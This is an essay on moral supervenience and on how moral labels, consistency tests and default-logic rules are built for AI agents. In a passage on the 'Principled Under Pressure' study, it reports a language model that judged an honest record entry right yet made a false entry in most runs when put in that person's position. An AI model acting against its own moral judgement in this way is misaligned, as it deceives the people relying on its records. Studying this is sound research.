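Grounding is an asymmetric relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. McPherson and Plunkett contrast it with causation. A joke may cause Roberto to smile, but the arrangement of his face grounds the fact that he is smiling. A *full* ground is enough by itself, while a *partial* ground is part of a full one. The fact that Zoe is human partially grounds the fact that she is a human philosopher, and the full ground also includes the fact that she is a philosopher.

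Suppose that every moral fact has a full ground in base facts. Supervenience then follows:

1. Take any wrong act *x*. Some base property *G* grounds its wrongness.
2. Let *y* be an act in any possible world that is exactly like *x* in its base properties. Then *y* also has *G*.
3. A full ground necessitates what it grounds, so *y* is wrong too.

The proof assumes that *G* does not include the identity of *x*. If part of what made Brenda's act permissible were that Brenda did it, Sam's matching act would lack *G*.

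This explains supervenience but not why *G* grounds wrongness. If nothing explains that, the non-naturalist has replaced a brute necessity with a brute case of grounding. The explanation may also be inconsistent with non-naturalism. Leary (2021) reports that some philosophers define non-naturalism as the claim that some normative facts are not fully grounded in non-normative facts. By that definition, anyone who accepts the explanation has given up non-naturalism. Others define it only as the claim that normative and descriptive properties are not identical, which is compatible with full grounding.

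Many philosophers who work on grounding say that essences explain grounding. For example, a certain arrangement of the face grounds a smile because having one's face arranged that way is just what smiling is. But if having *G* is just what it is for an act to be wrong, we are back to reducing wrongness to *G*.

### Hybrid properties

Stephanie Leary tried in 2017 to use essences without reducing goodness or wrongness to anything natural. Leary holds that facts about essences are *autonomous*, meaning that it makes no sense to ask for a metaphysical explanation of them. Leary compares this with causes. The Big Bang may have no cause because nothing came before it, but the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 has no cause because it isn't the sort of thing that can have one.

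Leary then distinguishes *pure* normative properties from *hybrid* ones. The essence of a pure property includes no non-normative condition that is sufficient for having it. The essence of a hybrid property includes a natural condition that is sufficient for having it, and also includes the fact that having it is sufficient for having some pure property.

McPherson and Plunkett illustrate this with courage. They suppose that being good to some extent is a pure property and being courageous is a hybrid one. It is part of the essence of courage that anyone who does a certain thing in the face of a certain danger is courageous, and that anyone courageous is to that extent good. The natural facts therefore guarantee some goodness. Both links come from the essence of courage, so the essence of goodness need not involve anything natural. Leary compares hybrid properties to double-sided tape because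 they connect natural properties to pure ones.

Hybrid properties can explain why goodness supervenes only if every possible case of goodness comes about through one of them. David Faraci objects that we then need to explain why nothing could be good without having a hybrid property. Leary answers that essences explain all necessities, so the reason has to lie in which essences there are and which there are not.

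McPherson and Plunkett concede that the links are not brute if essences are autonomous, but they doubt that we have any reason to believe in hybrid properties. These would have to cover every possible moral fact, and none could lead from the same natural conditions to the opposite verdict. They compare Leary's proposal with *occasionalism*, on which God continually intervenes to keep minds and bodies coordinated. That would explain why the two match, but it doesn't help someone who has no independent reason to believe in such a God.

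McPherson and Plunkett make the same point about essences with the example of George. Suppose somebody claims that hating broccoli is part of George's essence. If we knew this, we would have to stop asking why he hates it. But the fact that the claim would end our questions is no evidence for it. They therefore revise the principle about brute connections to say that it counts significantly against a theory to posit an *unexplained* fact that prevents discontinuous properties from combining freely, even if nobody could sensibly ask for an explanation of that fact.

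Ordinary claims about essence do not violate the revised principle. The essence of a water molecule is to consist of hydrogen and oxygen joined in a certain way, which shows how water is continuous with the rest of the physical world. In Leary's account, the essence of courage is supposed to connect things of radically different kinds. If it does, we might conclude that they were not so different after all. Under Rosen's classification of these views, Leary's is a form of naturalism.

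None of this proves that there are no hybrid properties, and McPherson and Plunkett do not claim that it does. Leary needs an example that we would find convincing even if we had never worried about supervenience. Thick properties such as courage and cruelty are the obvious candidates. But Leary would need a purely natural condition that is sufficient for being courageous, and when Roberts tried to trace cruelty back to non-evaluative facts, he kept finding more evaluative ones.

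### Fundamental moral laws

Suppose Alice's state is bad because she is in pain. On the view that moral laws mediate grounding, the full ground of the badness is her pain together with a law, such as the law that pain grounds badness. Rosen, T. M. Scanlon and Enoch have developed accounts that give fundamental moral laws or principles a role of this sort. Such a law suits non-naturalists because it can be a basic part of reality that is itself moral.

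The moral laws explain why two people in exactly the same pain, in worlds with the same laws, are both in a bad state. They can explain supervenience across all possible worlds only if every world has the same laws, and Rosen denies that every world does. Non-naturalists who disagree with Rosen have to say that the laws hold necessarily, which leaves the necessary connection between pain and badness unexplained.

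Shafer-Landau points out that every line of explanation ends somewhere, and that nobody asks a realist about physics what makes the most fundamental physical laws true. McPherson agrees that we can't avoid brute facts, but says it is much more controversial whether we ever need brute *necessary connections* between distinct properties. Most philosophers think the laws of physics could have been different, so these laws are not an example of brute metaphysical necessity. Another difference is that, without a law of gravity, it would be an enormous coincidence that everything falls as it does. We don't need fundamental moral laws to avoid a coincidence about pain and badness, because naturalism offers another explanation.

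A better defence might use Boris Kment and Tobias Wilsch's claim that laws are often, or even always, involved in grounding. The law linking pain to badness would then be no stranger than the law linking an arrangement of the face to a smile. McPherson and Plunkett would presumably answer that faces and smiles are continuous, so only the moral law prevents discontinuous properties from combining freely.

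The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a quickly growing literature on what moral laws and principles can explain, which includes Harjit Bhogal's *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience* (2024) and Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier's *Neo-Humean Moral Contingentism* (2025). Other philosophers have drawn on theories about what properties are. Ridge and Jussi Suikkanen have both considered *tropes*, which are particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple. Suikkanen returned to the subject in *Non-Naturalism, The Supervenience Challenge, Higher-Order Properties, and Trope Theory* (2024). The encyclopedia's main question about these proposals is whether they make progress or explain one necessity with another brute one.

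### Conceptual truths

Philip Stratton-Lake and Brad Hooker think there is no mystery about why reasons supervene. If you have a reason to go for a walk, something must provide it, such as the fact that the walk will be pleasant. They take this to be a conceptual truth that needs no further explanation.

McPherson answers that we cannot create a necessary connection between distinct properties by adopting a definition. Suppose I introduce the word "kats" and stipulate that it refers to cats and that "all kats wear hats" is true by definition. If that worked, every cat would wear a hat. A definition can succeed only if the things it describes actually fit it, and then we want to know why they do.

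The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two worries. If an infallible oracle told us that moral properties supervene, we could be sure of it but still wouldn't know why. Learning that supervenience is true by definition seems to leave us in the same position. We can also imagine properties that are just like moral ones except that they don't supervene. "Moral" might not be the right word for them, but if supervening is only a condition for using that word, it is unclear why we should care about the moral properties and ignore the others.

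Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have a reply to the comparison with the oracle. They distinguish *analytic* truths, which are true because of the meanings of words, from *conceptual* truths, which are true because of the essences of concepts. They think of concepts as abstract objects that exist outside anyone's mind. On this view, some conceptual truths are *fact-makers*, meaning that facts about moral concepts ground facts about which things have moral properties. If this is right, a conceptual truth would explain part of the pattern that the oracle only reports.

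However, this explanation covers too little. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that several substantive moral truths are conceptual, which is already an unusual position, but they do not claim that every necessary moral truth is. Supervenience concerns every possible moral difference, so any moral truth that the concepts left open would still need an explanation. It may also seem strange that a concept of wrongness, which we use to think about cruel acts, makes them wrong.

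### Moral explanations of supervenience

Matthew Kramer suggests that a realist should explain supervenience by the moral requirement to treat like cases alike. Anyone who treats two identical embezzlements differently is being unfair. But people can break a requirement, as a teacher with favourites does. Even a good requirement does not explain why the two embezzlements could not have differed morally.

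Another version avoids this problem by starting from basic moral truths that already link moral properties with base properties, such as the truth that torturing someone purely for fun is wrong. If such truths explain all other moral facts, every moral difference must come from a difference in the base properties these truths mention.

McPherson objects to the order of explanation in this version. Non-naturalists usually think "torturing for fun is wrong" is true because such acts have the property of being wrong. Here the moral truth explains why the acts have the property. That fits more easily with a view on which moral properties are nothing over and above the truths we state about them, and Kramer may hold such a view. McPherson's non-naturalist needs properties that exist in a stronger sense.

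Even if we reverse the order and say that truths always explain properties, the original problem comes back. The basic moral truths hold in every possible world, they link two very different kinds of thing, and nothing explains them.

### Hume's dictum without the demand for explanation

Gordon (2023), in *Resurrecting the Hume's Dictum argument against metaethical non-naturalism*, compares this sort of debate to a game of whack-a-mole. Critics rebut one explanation and non-naturalists produce another. The failures so far don't show that the next attempt will fail. Mark Schroeder has conjectured that every necessity is explained by some lack of distinctness. For example, a red square has to be red because being red is part of being a red square. If true, the conjecture would show in advance that non-naturalists cannot succeed, but it would also imply Hume's dictum, so Gordon thinks that critics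 should consider using the dictum directly.

One argument for a version of the dictum comes from theories of what is possible. A simple theory is that the fundamental properties can occur in any pattern. Suppose there are two states of mind and two fundamental properties, being painful and being bad. Then there are four yes-or-no facts, and so 2⁴ = 16 patterns. If a state had to be bad exactly when it was painful, only four of these would be possible.

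Gordon combines this theory with global supervenience. Suppose that badness is a fundamental property and that something in our world is bad. The pattern of fundamental non-moral properties in our world fixes all its other non-moral properties, and by supervenience the non-moral properties together fix the moral ones. Every possible world with that pattern therefore contains something bad. But if fundamental properties can occur in any pattern, there is also a possible world with the same non-moral pattern in which nothing is bad. These claims contradict each other, and Gordon suggests giving up non-naturalism. Explaining the link between pain and badness would not affect the argument, which rules out any such link between fundamental properties.

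Gordon's other argument relies on what we can conceive. In the philosophy of mind, dualists think that experience is radically different from anything physical, and they easily conceive of *zombies*, creatures physically just like us but with no experience. If moral properties are radically different from natural ones, we should be able to conceive of our world without moral properties. Hattiangadi also argued from non-naturalism and conceivability but concluded that supervenience is false, whereas Gordon keeps supervenience and concludes that non-naturalism faces a problem.

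Many non-naturalists will reply that they cannot conceive of such a world. Gordon answers that "just too different" then begins to lose its meaning, because moral properties would be so different from natural ones that no reduction is possible, and yet we could not conceive of the natural ones without them. That seems a fair challenge, but a critic who uses the dictum also has to defend a whole theory of what is possible or of how we know it, while McPherson needs only the modest claim that brute connections count against a theory.

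### How heavy the burden is

Some non-naturalists are willing to leave supervenience unexplained. Nick Zangwill thinks we can simply embrace brute supervenience, and Enoch says the need to explain it should not weigh very heavily when we choose a theory. Horgan and Timmons suggested that only naturalists have reason to object to brute supervenience. But McPherson points out that avoiding unexplained necessities is common practice throughout metaphysics. Non-naturalists usually argue from intuitions, so it is awkward for them to dismiss the widespread intuition that such necessities are suspicious. Rosen adds that anyone who accepts a brute necessity has to give up the theory that essences explain all necessary truths.

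Mathematics is probably the best precedent for a brute necessity. *Platonists* think that numbers exist as abstract objects and that truths about them hold necessarily, perhaps with no deeper explanation. Even if Platonism is the best theory of mathematics, as McPherson grants for the sake of argument, the example would show only that our most successful body of knowledge can justify accepting a brute necessity. Ethics has no comparable record of agreement, though a non-naturalist could answer that we are as sure it is wrong to torture someone for fun as we are of most theorems.

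## Writing, learning and testing the labelling function

Even a realist who could fully explain why moral properties supervene would not yet know which acts are wrong. Supervenience guarantees that some function maps the base properties to the moral facts, but not that the function is short or that anyone could write it down or learn it from examples.

The bridge model with 270 states and four label sets has 4^270 = 2^540 possible labellings. Writing one out as a table takes 540 bits, two for each state. There are fewer than 2^500 strings of under 500 bits, so in any given notation fewer than one labelling in 2^40 (about a trillion) can be described that briefly. The usual labelling is an exception because it can be described in one sentence: *B* is true when somebody is on the bridge, and *D* is true when somebody is in the water.

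Supervenience does not help a learner choose among the candidates either. A learner who has seen the correct labels for 200 of the states still has 4^70 ways to label the other 70. To predict the label of an unseen state, the learner has to assume some regularity, for example that the labels never depend on the agent's position. The 270 states then fall into nine groups, and one example from each group is enough. If swapping the two people also leaves the label unchanged, six examples are enough.

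### Whether moral verdicts have a pattern

Modellers know that *B* and *D* are regular in these ways because they defined the labels themselves. Particularists and generalists disagree about whether verdicts such as "right" follow any comparable pattern.

Anyone who accepts supervenience can build a true generalisation about right acts in the same way as in the coextension argument, by joining every complete description of a right act with "or". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that particularists, such as Margaret Little and Dancy, and generalists, such as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, generally refuse to count these "supervenience functions" as moral principles. Such a function is an enormous disjunction that doesn't explain why any of the acts is right. It is also full of irrelevant details, such as the weather on the day of every rescue.

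Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith nevertheless think that supervenience can be part of an argument for principles. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* they start from the way descriptive information changes our judgements. We learn that an act broke a promise and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and we judge the act right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to our first verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument in four steps:

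1. Worlds that are naturally identical are morally identical.
2. So there is a true conditional of the form "whatever is *N* is right", where *N* is a long disjunction of natural descriptions.
3. The descriptions in *N* must have something in common.
4. A true conditional of this kind, whose descriptions have something in common, is a moral principle.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Jackson, Pettit and Smith defend it by pointing out that we can use the word "right" competently, even for acts unlike any we have met. There may be infinitely many possible right acts, and nobody can learn the word by going through them all. They conclude that we must have grasped something the acts have in common.

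Dancy replies with the *prototype theory* of concepts, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s. We learn the word "bird" from typical birds, which have feathers and fly. A penguin can't fly and some chicks have no feathers, but we count them as birds because they have enough of the typical features. Perhaps we learn "right" from typical right acts in the same way. Rescuing a child from a pond, giving to Oxfam and killing an attacker in self-defence don't seem to have much in common at the natural level.

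This shows that a learner doesn't need to find one feature that every case shares, but it is less clear that it shows there is no pattern. Suppose a child calls something a bird if it has at least three of these features: feathers, wings, a beak, the ability to fly, and having hatched from an egg. Penguins and featherless chicks pass, while bats and turtles fail. That rule takes one line, and a computer could apply it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that the cases have in common that they score at least three. Dancy would have to add that, for "right", nobody can list the typical features or say how many are enough, but that would again leave unexplained how people learn the word.

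In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends the view that right acts share no descriptive pattern, but concludes only that particularism is still viable. McKeever and Ridge, who oppose particularism, make the stronger claim that nobody could reliably judge a full range of new cases unless a finite number of considerations, enablers and defeaters worked together in regular ways. Critics answer that this exaggerates people's moral wisdom, which on one view is a skill that covers a great deal but can fail in utterly unfamiliar circumstances. The same is likely true of a labelling function learned from examples.

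Dancy also thinks that good judges can do without principles, which he calls "at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. This wouldn't show that morality has no rules, since fluent speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without thinking of a rule, even though grammar has rules. Either way, people can often label a case without being able to state a rule for it, so a modeller who has no definition can ask people for labels instead.

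### Written rules and learned labels

A hand-written definition of *D* applies to every state, including those nobody has looked at, and anyone can inspect it. Its mistakes are systematic, such as counting everyone in the warm pond as drowning. A classifier trained on human labels needs no definition, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

Two bachelor's theses from Delft show both sorts of failure. The students tried two ways of scoring commands in a text game on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One was a classifier trained on tweets that people had annotated with moral values, and the other was a dictionary in which each word has a hand-coded score. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, found that adding a full stop to a command could completely change the classifier's output, and that no rewording led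 it to classify killing a troll as immoral. The dictionary's scores were easy to trace, but it scored "Killing is bad" as immoral because the sentence contains the word "killing".

Timmerman (2023), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do*, ran both tools on the commands needed to finish a set of games. Earlier annotators had marked 465 of the actions as morally significant. The dictionary detected 10 of them, and the classifier called only one action immoral. These were small projects with tools that are now old, and the students eventually labelled the commands by hand. But the classifier's output changed with a full stop, which no moral fact depends on, so the classifier was responding to something outside the supervenience base.

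### What annotators have labelled

The games came from Jiminy Cricket, an early large-scale attempt at moral labelling. It consists of 25 text adventures by Infocom, in which a player types commands such as "open the door" and reads the game's reply. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) describes how graduate and undergraduate students learned the games' programming language and read more than 400,000 lines of source code. Over six months, they marked the lines that corresponded to morally significant events.

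Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and its degree of seriousness from 1 to 3. Killing a person has degree 3, theft degree 2 and lying degree 1. The students included an event if at least one of several moral traditions would count it as significant. They labelled an event bad if it was bad in some respect, so the labels are contributory rather than overall verdicts.

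Hendrycks and colleagues describe the labelling as annotating every possible game state, but the games output a label for each action the agent takes. The label can also depend on the action's result, since an attempted theft has degree 2 if it succeeds and degree 1 if it fails. The labelling therefore applies to steps, as it does in a reward machine. The program outputs a label whenever the marked code runs, so the same step always gets the same label, even if a student labelled it wrongly.

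To measure agreement, Hendrycks and colleagues had two annotators label 42 scenarios from three of the games. The annotators agreed every time on the broad category (good or bad, for the agent or for others) and 95 per cent of the time once the degree was included. Both compared the scenarios with the same list of examples, so the result mainly shows that two people can apply one scheme consistently. It does not show that they would have picked out the same events, or that people with a different scheme would agree with them. The sample is also so small that two annotators who disagreed about the category in 7 per cent of all scenarios would still have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on all 42.

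Hendrycks and colleagues then compared the students' labels with those of a learned classifier. They trained agents to play the games and heavily penalised any action labelled immoral. Without the penalty, the total harm an agent did to others in an episode, weighted by severity, averaged 3.13. It fell to 1.90 with the classifier's labels and to 0.13 with the students'. The agents finished about 3.5 to 3.7 per cent of the games in all three cases.

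The classifier scored only 63.4 per cent on a hard set of moral questions. It also had a problem that better training could not fix, because its only input was the agent's command, written as a sentence such as "I take the lamp." If taking a lamp is theft in one room and harmless in another, the classifier receives the same input both times, so it gives the same answer and must be wrong once.

The Delft students later relabelled *Suspect*, one of the 25 games, with a score from −3 to 3 on each of the five values. "Try to break the lock", for instance, has −2 for fairness and authority and 0 for the other three. Timmerman reports that the five students disagreed on many of the labels at first, and that they discussed the actions that came up often until they agreed. The final labels do not show where they had disagreed.

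Recent datasets also tend to label actions or conduct. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) presents situations in which breaking a moral norm would be convenient, each followed by two to four options. It labels each option as consistent with the norm, violating it or neutral, and most scenarios include a neutral option. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses five labels for who is at fault in a personal conflict: the narrator, the other party, everyone, no one, or no verdict.

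Two people used these five categories to classify 100 free-form replies by language models, and agreed on 66.1 per cent of them. Their *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.57. It is defined as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ works out at about 0.21. When the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator, agreement rose to 88.7 per cent and kappa to 0.76. These annotators only had to work out what verdict somebody else's text expressed. People who have to reach a verdict themselves might well agree less.

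### A test for conflicting labels

Suppose a modeller has a set of records, each pairing a state with the label an annotator gave it. The basic test groups the records by state and flags any state with two different labels. If every label is correct, a flagged state is too coarse.

Here is a made-up example with two states from the bridge model. Four annotators have watched a clip of each and said whether the agent is required to attempt a rescue.

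| State | First label | Second label | Third label | Fourth label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*: one person in the water, the other absent | required | required | required | not required |
| *v*: one person on the bridge, the other absent | not required | not required | not required | not required |

The test flags *u*, and the modeller has to find out why. The fourth annotator may have pressed the wrong button, which the modeller can check by showing them the same clip again. If they give the same label, the modeller can compare the four clips. Perhaps the person in the fourth clip is swimming strongly, and the state has no variable for whether someone can swim. Or the clips may look the same at this moment but differ in what happened earlier. If the swimmer had just told the agent to leave him alone because he was training for a race, the modeller needs to label histories or add a memory.

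If all four annotators watch the same clip, with the same history, and still disagree, the disagreement may be a moral one. The fourth may think that a delivery agent owes nothing to strangers. Enlarging the state would not help, because each annotator may have a well-defined function from states to verdicts, and the functions differ. The modeller can keep separate labellings, choose one and defend it, or use a label such as *D* that all four accept. Adding the annotator's name to the state would remove the conflict, but the name is not a fact about the person in the water.

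Two annotators who disagree with each other do not violate ascriptive supervenience, which constrains only the judgements of a single person.

A majority vote works well for correcting data-entry slips, but in a split like this it would delete the only record of a strong swimmer.

The size of the conflict in a whole dataset can be measured by the *conditional entropy* of the label given the state, which is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the state:

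*H*(*L* | *S*) = −Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₗ *p*(*l* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*l* | *s*).

For *u*, the inner sum gives −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) ≈ 0.81 bits. For *v* it gives 0. Each state has half the records, so

*H*(*L* | *S*) ≈ ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.41 bits.

If the state were unknown, the uncertainty about the label would be 0.95 bits, because three of the eight labels are "required" and five are "not required". Knowing the state removes a little over half of this uncertainty. If the labels supervene on the state and contain no errors, the conditional entropy of the label given the state must be 0.

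A positive conditional entropy does not show that supervenience fails, even for the state as the model describes it. If annotators pick the wrong one of two labels 5 per cent of the time, the conditional entropy in a large dataset will be about 0.29 bits even when a correct labelling function exists.

### Why zero entropy can mean little

A value of 0 is also weak evidence when each state has only a few records. If a quarter of all annotators would say "required" about *v*, four annotators chosen at random would still be unanimous about a third of the time, since (¾)⁴ + (¼)⁴ ≈ 0.32. So *v* may be just as contested as *u*.

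If there are many states, the test may have no records of the same state to compare. A sample of 100 records from the small map with 36,000 states contains 4,950 pairs. If all states are equally likely, each pair has a 1 in 36,000 chance of sharing a state, so there is an 87 per cent chance that no state occurs twice. When no state recurs, the conditional entropy is 0 even if the labels are random. A modeller should therefore report how many states recurred along with the entropy.

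The same thing can happen when a modeller repairs a flagged state. Adding a variable for swimming splits *u* into two states without conflicts, but so would adding the clip number. The more variables the state has, the fewer records share a state and the easier it is to get 0. A new variable deserves some confidence if there is reason to think it matters and it also removes conflicts in records the modeller did not use to choose it.

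### Pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways

A modeller can construct two cases that should have the same label, as in the swap test, instead of waiting for a state to recur. If the labels differ, the modeller can tell that the labelling function is wrong without knowing which label is correct.

This kind of test suits language models, which receive a description in words instead of a state. Two descriptions of the same situation should get the same verdict. A paired test has to allow for the fact that a model may answer differently even when the text is identical, because its output is partly random.

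van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 personal dilemmas from early 2025 from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another language model then rewrote them. Some rewrites made a surface edit, such as changing the weather, adding a trivial sentence or removing a short one. Others changed the point of view, either to a third-person account or to a first-person account without the forum's jargon. Two people checked 100 rewritten dilemmas and found that all of them kept the central moral conflict. Each verdict on a rewrite was then compared with the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original. The table also gives the percentage of dilemmas for which those three runs did not all agree.

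| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Verdict changed by surface edit | Verdict changed by point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column of figures as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond it. This probably understates the effect of the edits, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new run has to differ from the majority. If a model gives an unusual verdict 2 per cent of the time, its three runs will disagree about 6 per cent of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority only about 2 per cent of the time. So the edits probably caused some of the changes that followed them.

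The effect of point of view is much larger, but harder to interpret. People telling their own story may leave out what makes them look bad, so a sensible judge might trust a first-person account less. In that case, the narrator's identity is evidence about what happened. The models also received different instructions for each format, which alone could have changed some verdicts.

Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. On the original dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put general directions, changed 22.5 per cent. Neither change adds information about the dilemma, so these results are clearer evidence of a fault than the results on point of view. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, changing 19.4 per cent of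 their verdicts.

All these models are fairly old, and newer ones have done better on paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) reports tests of five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10 pairs of scenarios that differ only in wording. Every model gave matching verdicts on 9 or 10 of the pairs. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way.

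The same experiments included a version of the swap test with 10 scenarios, each in three variants that differed only in a person's demographic group. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 3 of the 10 scenarios and GPT-5.5 on 2. With extended reasoning, each model was inconsistent on 1. The measure does not show which group got the harsher verdict.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) includes a larger test of paraphrases. In one scenario, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are out in the rain, and the model has to choose which to move under cover first. Across 262 such prompts and four models, rewording produced no statistically reliable change in how often a model put the living creature first. The paper notes that other rewordings might still have an effect. Comparing overall rates can also miss changes that cancel out,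 such as ten verdicts moving from the dog to the painting and ten moving the other way.

### Consistent but wrong

Training can make a model more consistent on one kind of pair with little improvement on another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed a base model's choice in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous moral dilemmas. After training in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments, this fell to 6.6 per cent. But when another test presented the same conflict from each side, the base model took the narrator's side both times in 45.3 per cent of cases, and the trained model did so in 44.0 per cent.

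Putting four chosen examples in the prompt worked better on both tests, reducing the figures to 2.1 and 26.8 per cent without any training. This made the model more consistent, but it also became less accurate on clear-cut scenarios, calling 32 of 587 irresolvable, compared with 5 before.

A language model may also act against its own moral judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* tests this by writing each scenario twice with the same facts, once about a third person and once addressed to the model as that person. In one scenario, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that the person should make an honest entry in a record, but it made the false entry in 20 of 32 runs when it was in that person's position. A modeller who uses a language model to supply labels therefore cannot assume that the same model will act on them.

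A function that always returned the same label would pass all these paired tests, as it would the swap test. Modellers therefore also need pairs in which a small change of wording makes a large moral difference. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes 30 such pairs. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" or "to shave him".

In another pair, a person always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves in the first version, and before buying food for their children in the second. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32 between the two versions, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81.

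## Deriving obligations and actions from the labels

A labelling function could pass all these tests and still not settle what the agent should do. The label *D* means that somebody is drowning, but the agent needs something more to get from that label to a rescue. Baum and colleagues provide this with default rules, in a logic of reasons developed by the philosopher John Horty.

### Default theories

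A *default theory* consists of a set *W* of propositions that the reasoner takes as given, a set of default rules that each lead from a premise to a conclusion, and an order of priority among the rules, which may leave some pairs unranked.

A *scenario* is any set of the rules, and we can think of it as the rules a reasoner has provisionally accepted. Relative to a scenario *S*, a rule is

- *triggered* if its premise follows from *W* and the conclusions of the rules in *S*
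- *conflicted* if *W* and the conclusions of the rules in *S* together contradict its conclusion
- *defeated* if some triggered rule has higher priority, and that rule's conclusion, together with *W*, contradicts its own
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. To test a scenario, we suppose that the reasoner accepts its rules, work out which rules are then binding, and check whether the two sets are the same. The conclusions of a proper scenario are the reasoner's obligations.

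### The bridge rules worked through

Baum and colleagues use two rules for the bridge world:

1. *B* → wait
2. *D* → rescue

Rule 2 has priority over rule 1. "Wait" means staying off the bridge, so the agent may still do other things. The two rules give four scenarios: ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}.

If the label set is {*B*}, then *W* = {*B*}. This triggers only rule 1, and nothing contradicts waiting, so rule 1 is the only binding rule whichever scenario we start from. The only proper scenario is therefore {1}, and the agent has to wait. By the same reasoning, the label set {*D*} gives the proper scenario {2}, and the agent has to attempt a rescue. With no labels, no rule is triggered, and the agent can continue its delivery.

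Now suppose the label set is {*B*, *D*} and the agent can both wait and rescue someone. These labels trigger both rules. Rule 2 has higher priority, but it does not defeat rule 1, because rescuing someone does not contradict waiting. Both rules are binding relative to every scenario, so {1, 2} is the only proper scenario and the agent has both obligations.

If the two acts exclude each other, *W* also contains the proposition "not both wait and rescue". The four scenarios then come out as follows:

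| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1, 2 | none | 1 | 2 | no |
| {1} | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | none | no |
| {2} | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| {1, 2} | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | none | no |

In the last row, the conclusions of the two rules are inconsistent with *W*, and inconsistent premises entail the negation of every statement. Only {2} is proper, so the agent must attempt the rescue and has no obligation to wait.

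### The same labels with different obligations

In the last two cases the label set is {*B*, *D*}, but the obligations differ. The extra proposition in *W* comes from the state.

For each kind of act, Baum and colleagues collect the actions with which the agent could begin it. If two acts have no such action in common, the agent adds to *W* that they exclude each other. In two example states, *p* and *q*, the agent is on the northern shore and a person is standing on the first field of the bridge, directly to the south. In *p*, a second person is drowning off the southern shore. In *q*, the second person is drowning right beside the bridge, diagonally south-west of the agent.

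| | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | {*B*, *D*} | {*B*, *D*} |
| Actions that begin a rescue | south | south, west |
| Actions compatible with waiting | all except south | all except south |
| Actions that do both | none | west |
| Obligations | rescue | wait and rescue |

In *q* the agent can step west along the shore and pull the person out from there, without going near the bridge.

No function from label sets to obligations can give the correct obligations for both *p* and *q*, because both states have the label set {*B*, *D*}. In a table with one row for each label set, they would share a row. If that row contained only "rescue", the agent in *q* would be free to step south and push somebody into the water for no reason. If it contained both obligations, the agent in *p* would have no permissible action.

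The obligations supervene on the state as long as the rules, their priorities and the lists of actions stay fixed. They would also supervene on the labels if the modeller added a label for "waiting and rescuing exclude each other", but somebody would have to work out where that label applies. Baum and colleagues assume the agent is given the list of actions for every kind of act in every state, and describe learning these lists as a challenge for future work.

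### Rules without a priority

Suppose the agent has both rules but has not learned which has priority. In *p*, neither rule defeats the other, so both {1} and {2} are proper scenarios. The agent picks one at random. Dargasz explains that this prevents the kind of inaction found in the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay.

The agent may therefore wait on its first visit to *p* and attempt a rescue on its second. The state fixes the set of options but not the obligation the agent acts on. This is consistent with moral supervenience because, on the account Baum and colleagues adopt, the agent has the same overall obligation in *p* on both visits, which is to wait or rescue.

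Two agents can also infer different obligations in the same state because they have learned different rules. Baum and colleagues call an action *internally* justified if the reasons the agent has support it overall, and *externally* justified if the reasons that actually exist do. An agent that has never learned rule 2 is internally justified in walking past a drowning person. Moral supervenience concerns what an agent actually ought to do, which could not differ between two agents in identical situations merely because one had been taught less.

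### From obligations to actions

Once the agent has chosen a proper scenario, it applies a *moral shield*, which keeps only the actions that comply with every obligation in the scenario. With the label set {*B*}, when the agent is in front of the bridge, the shield removes the step south and keeps the other five actions, and the agent picks the best one for its delivery. In *p* the shield allows only the step south, and in *q* only the step west.

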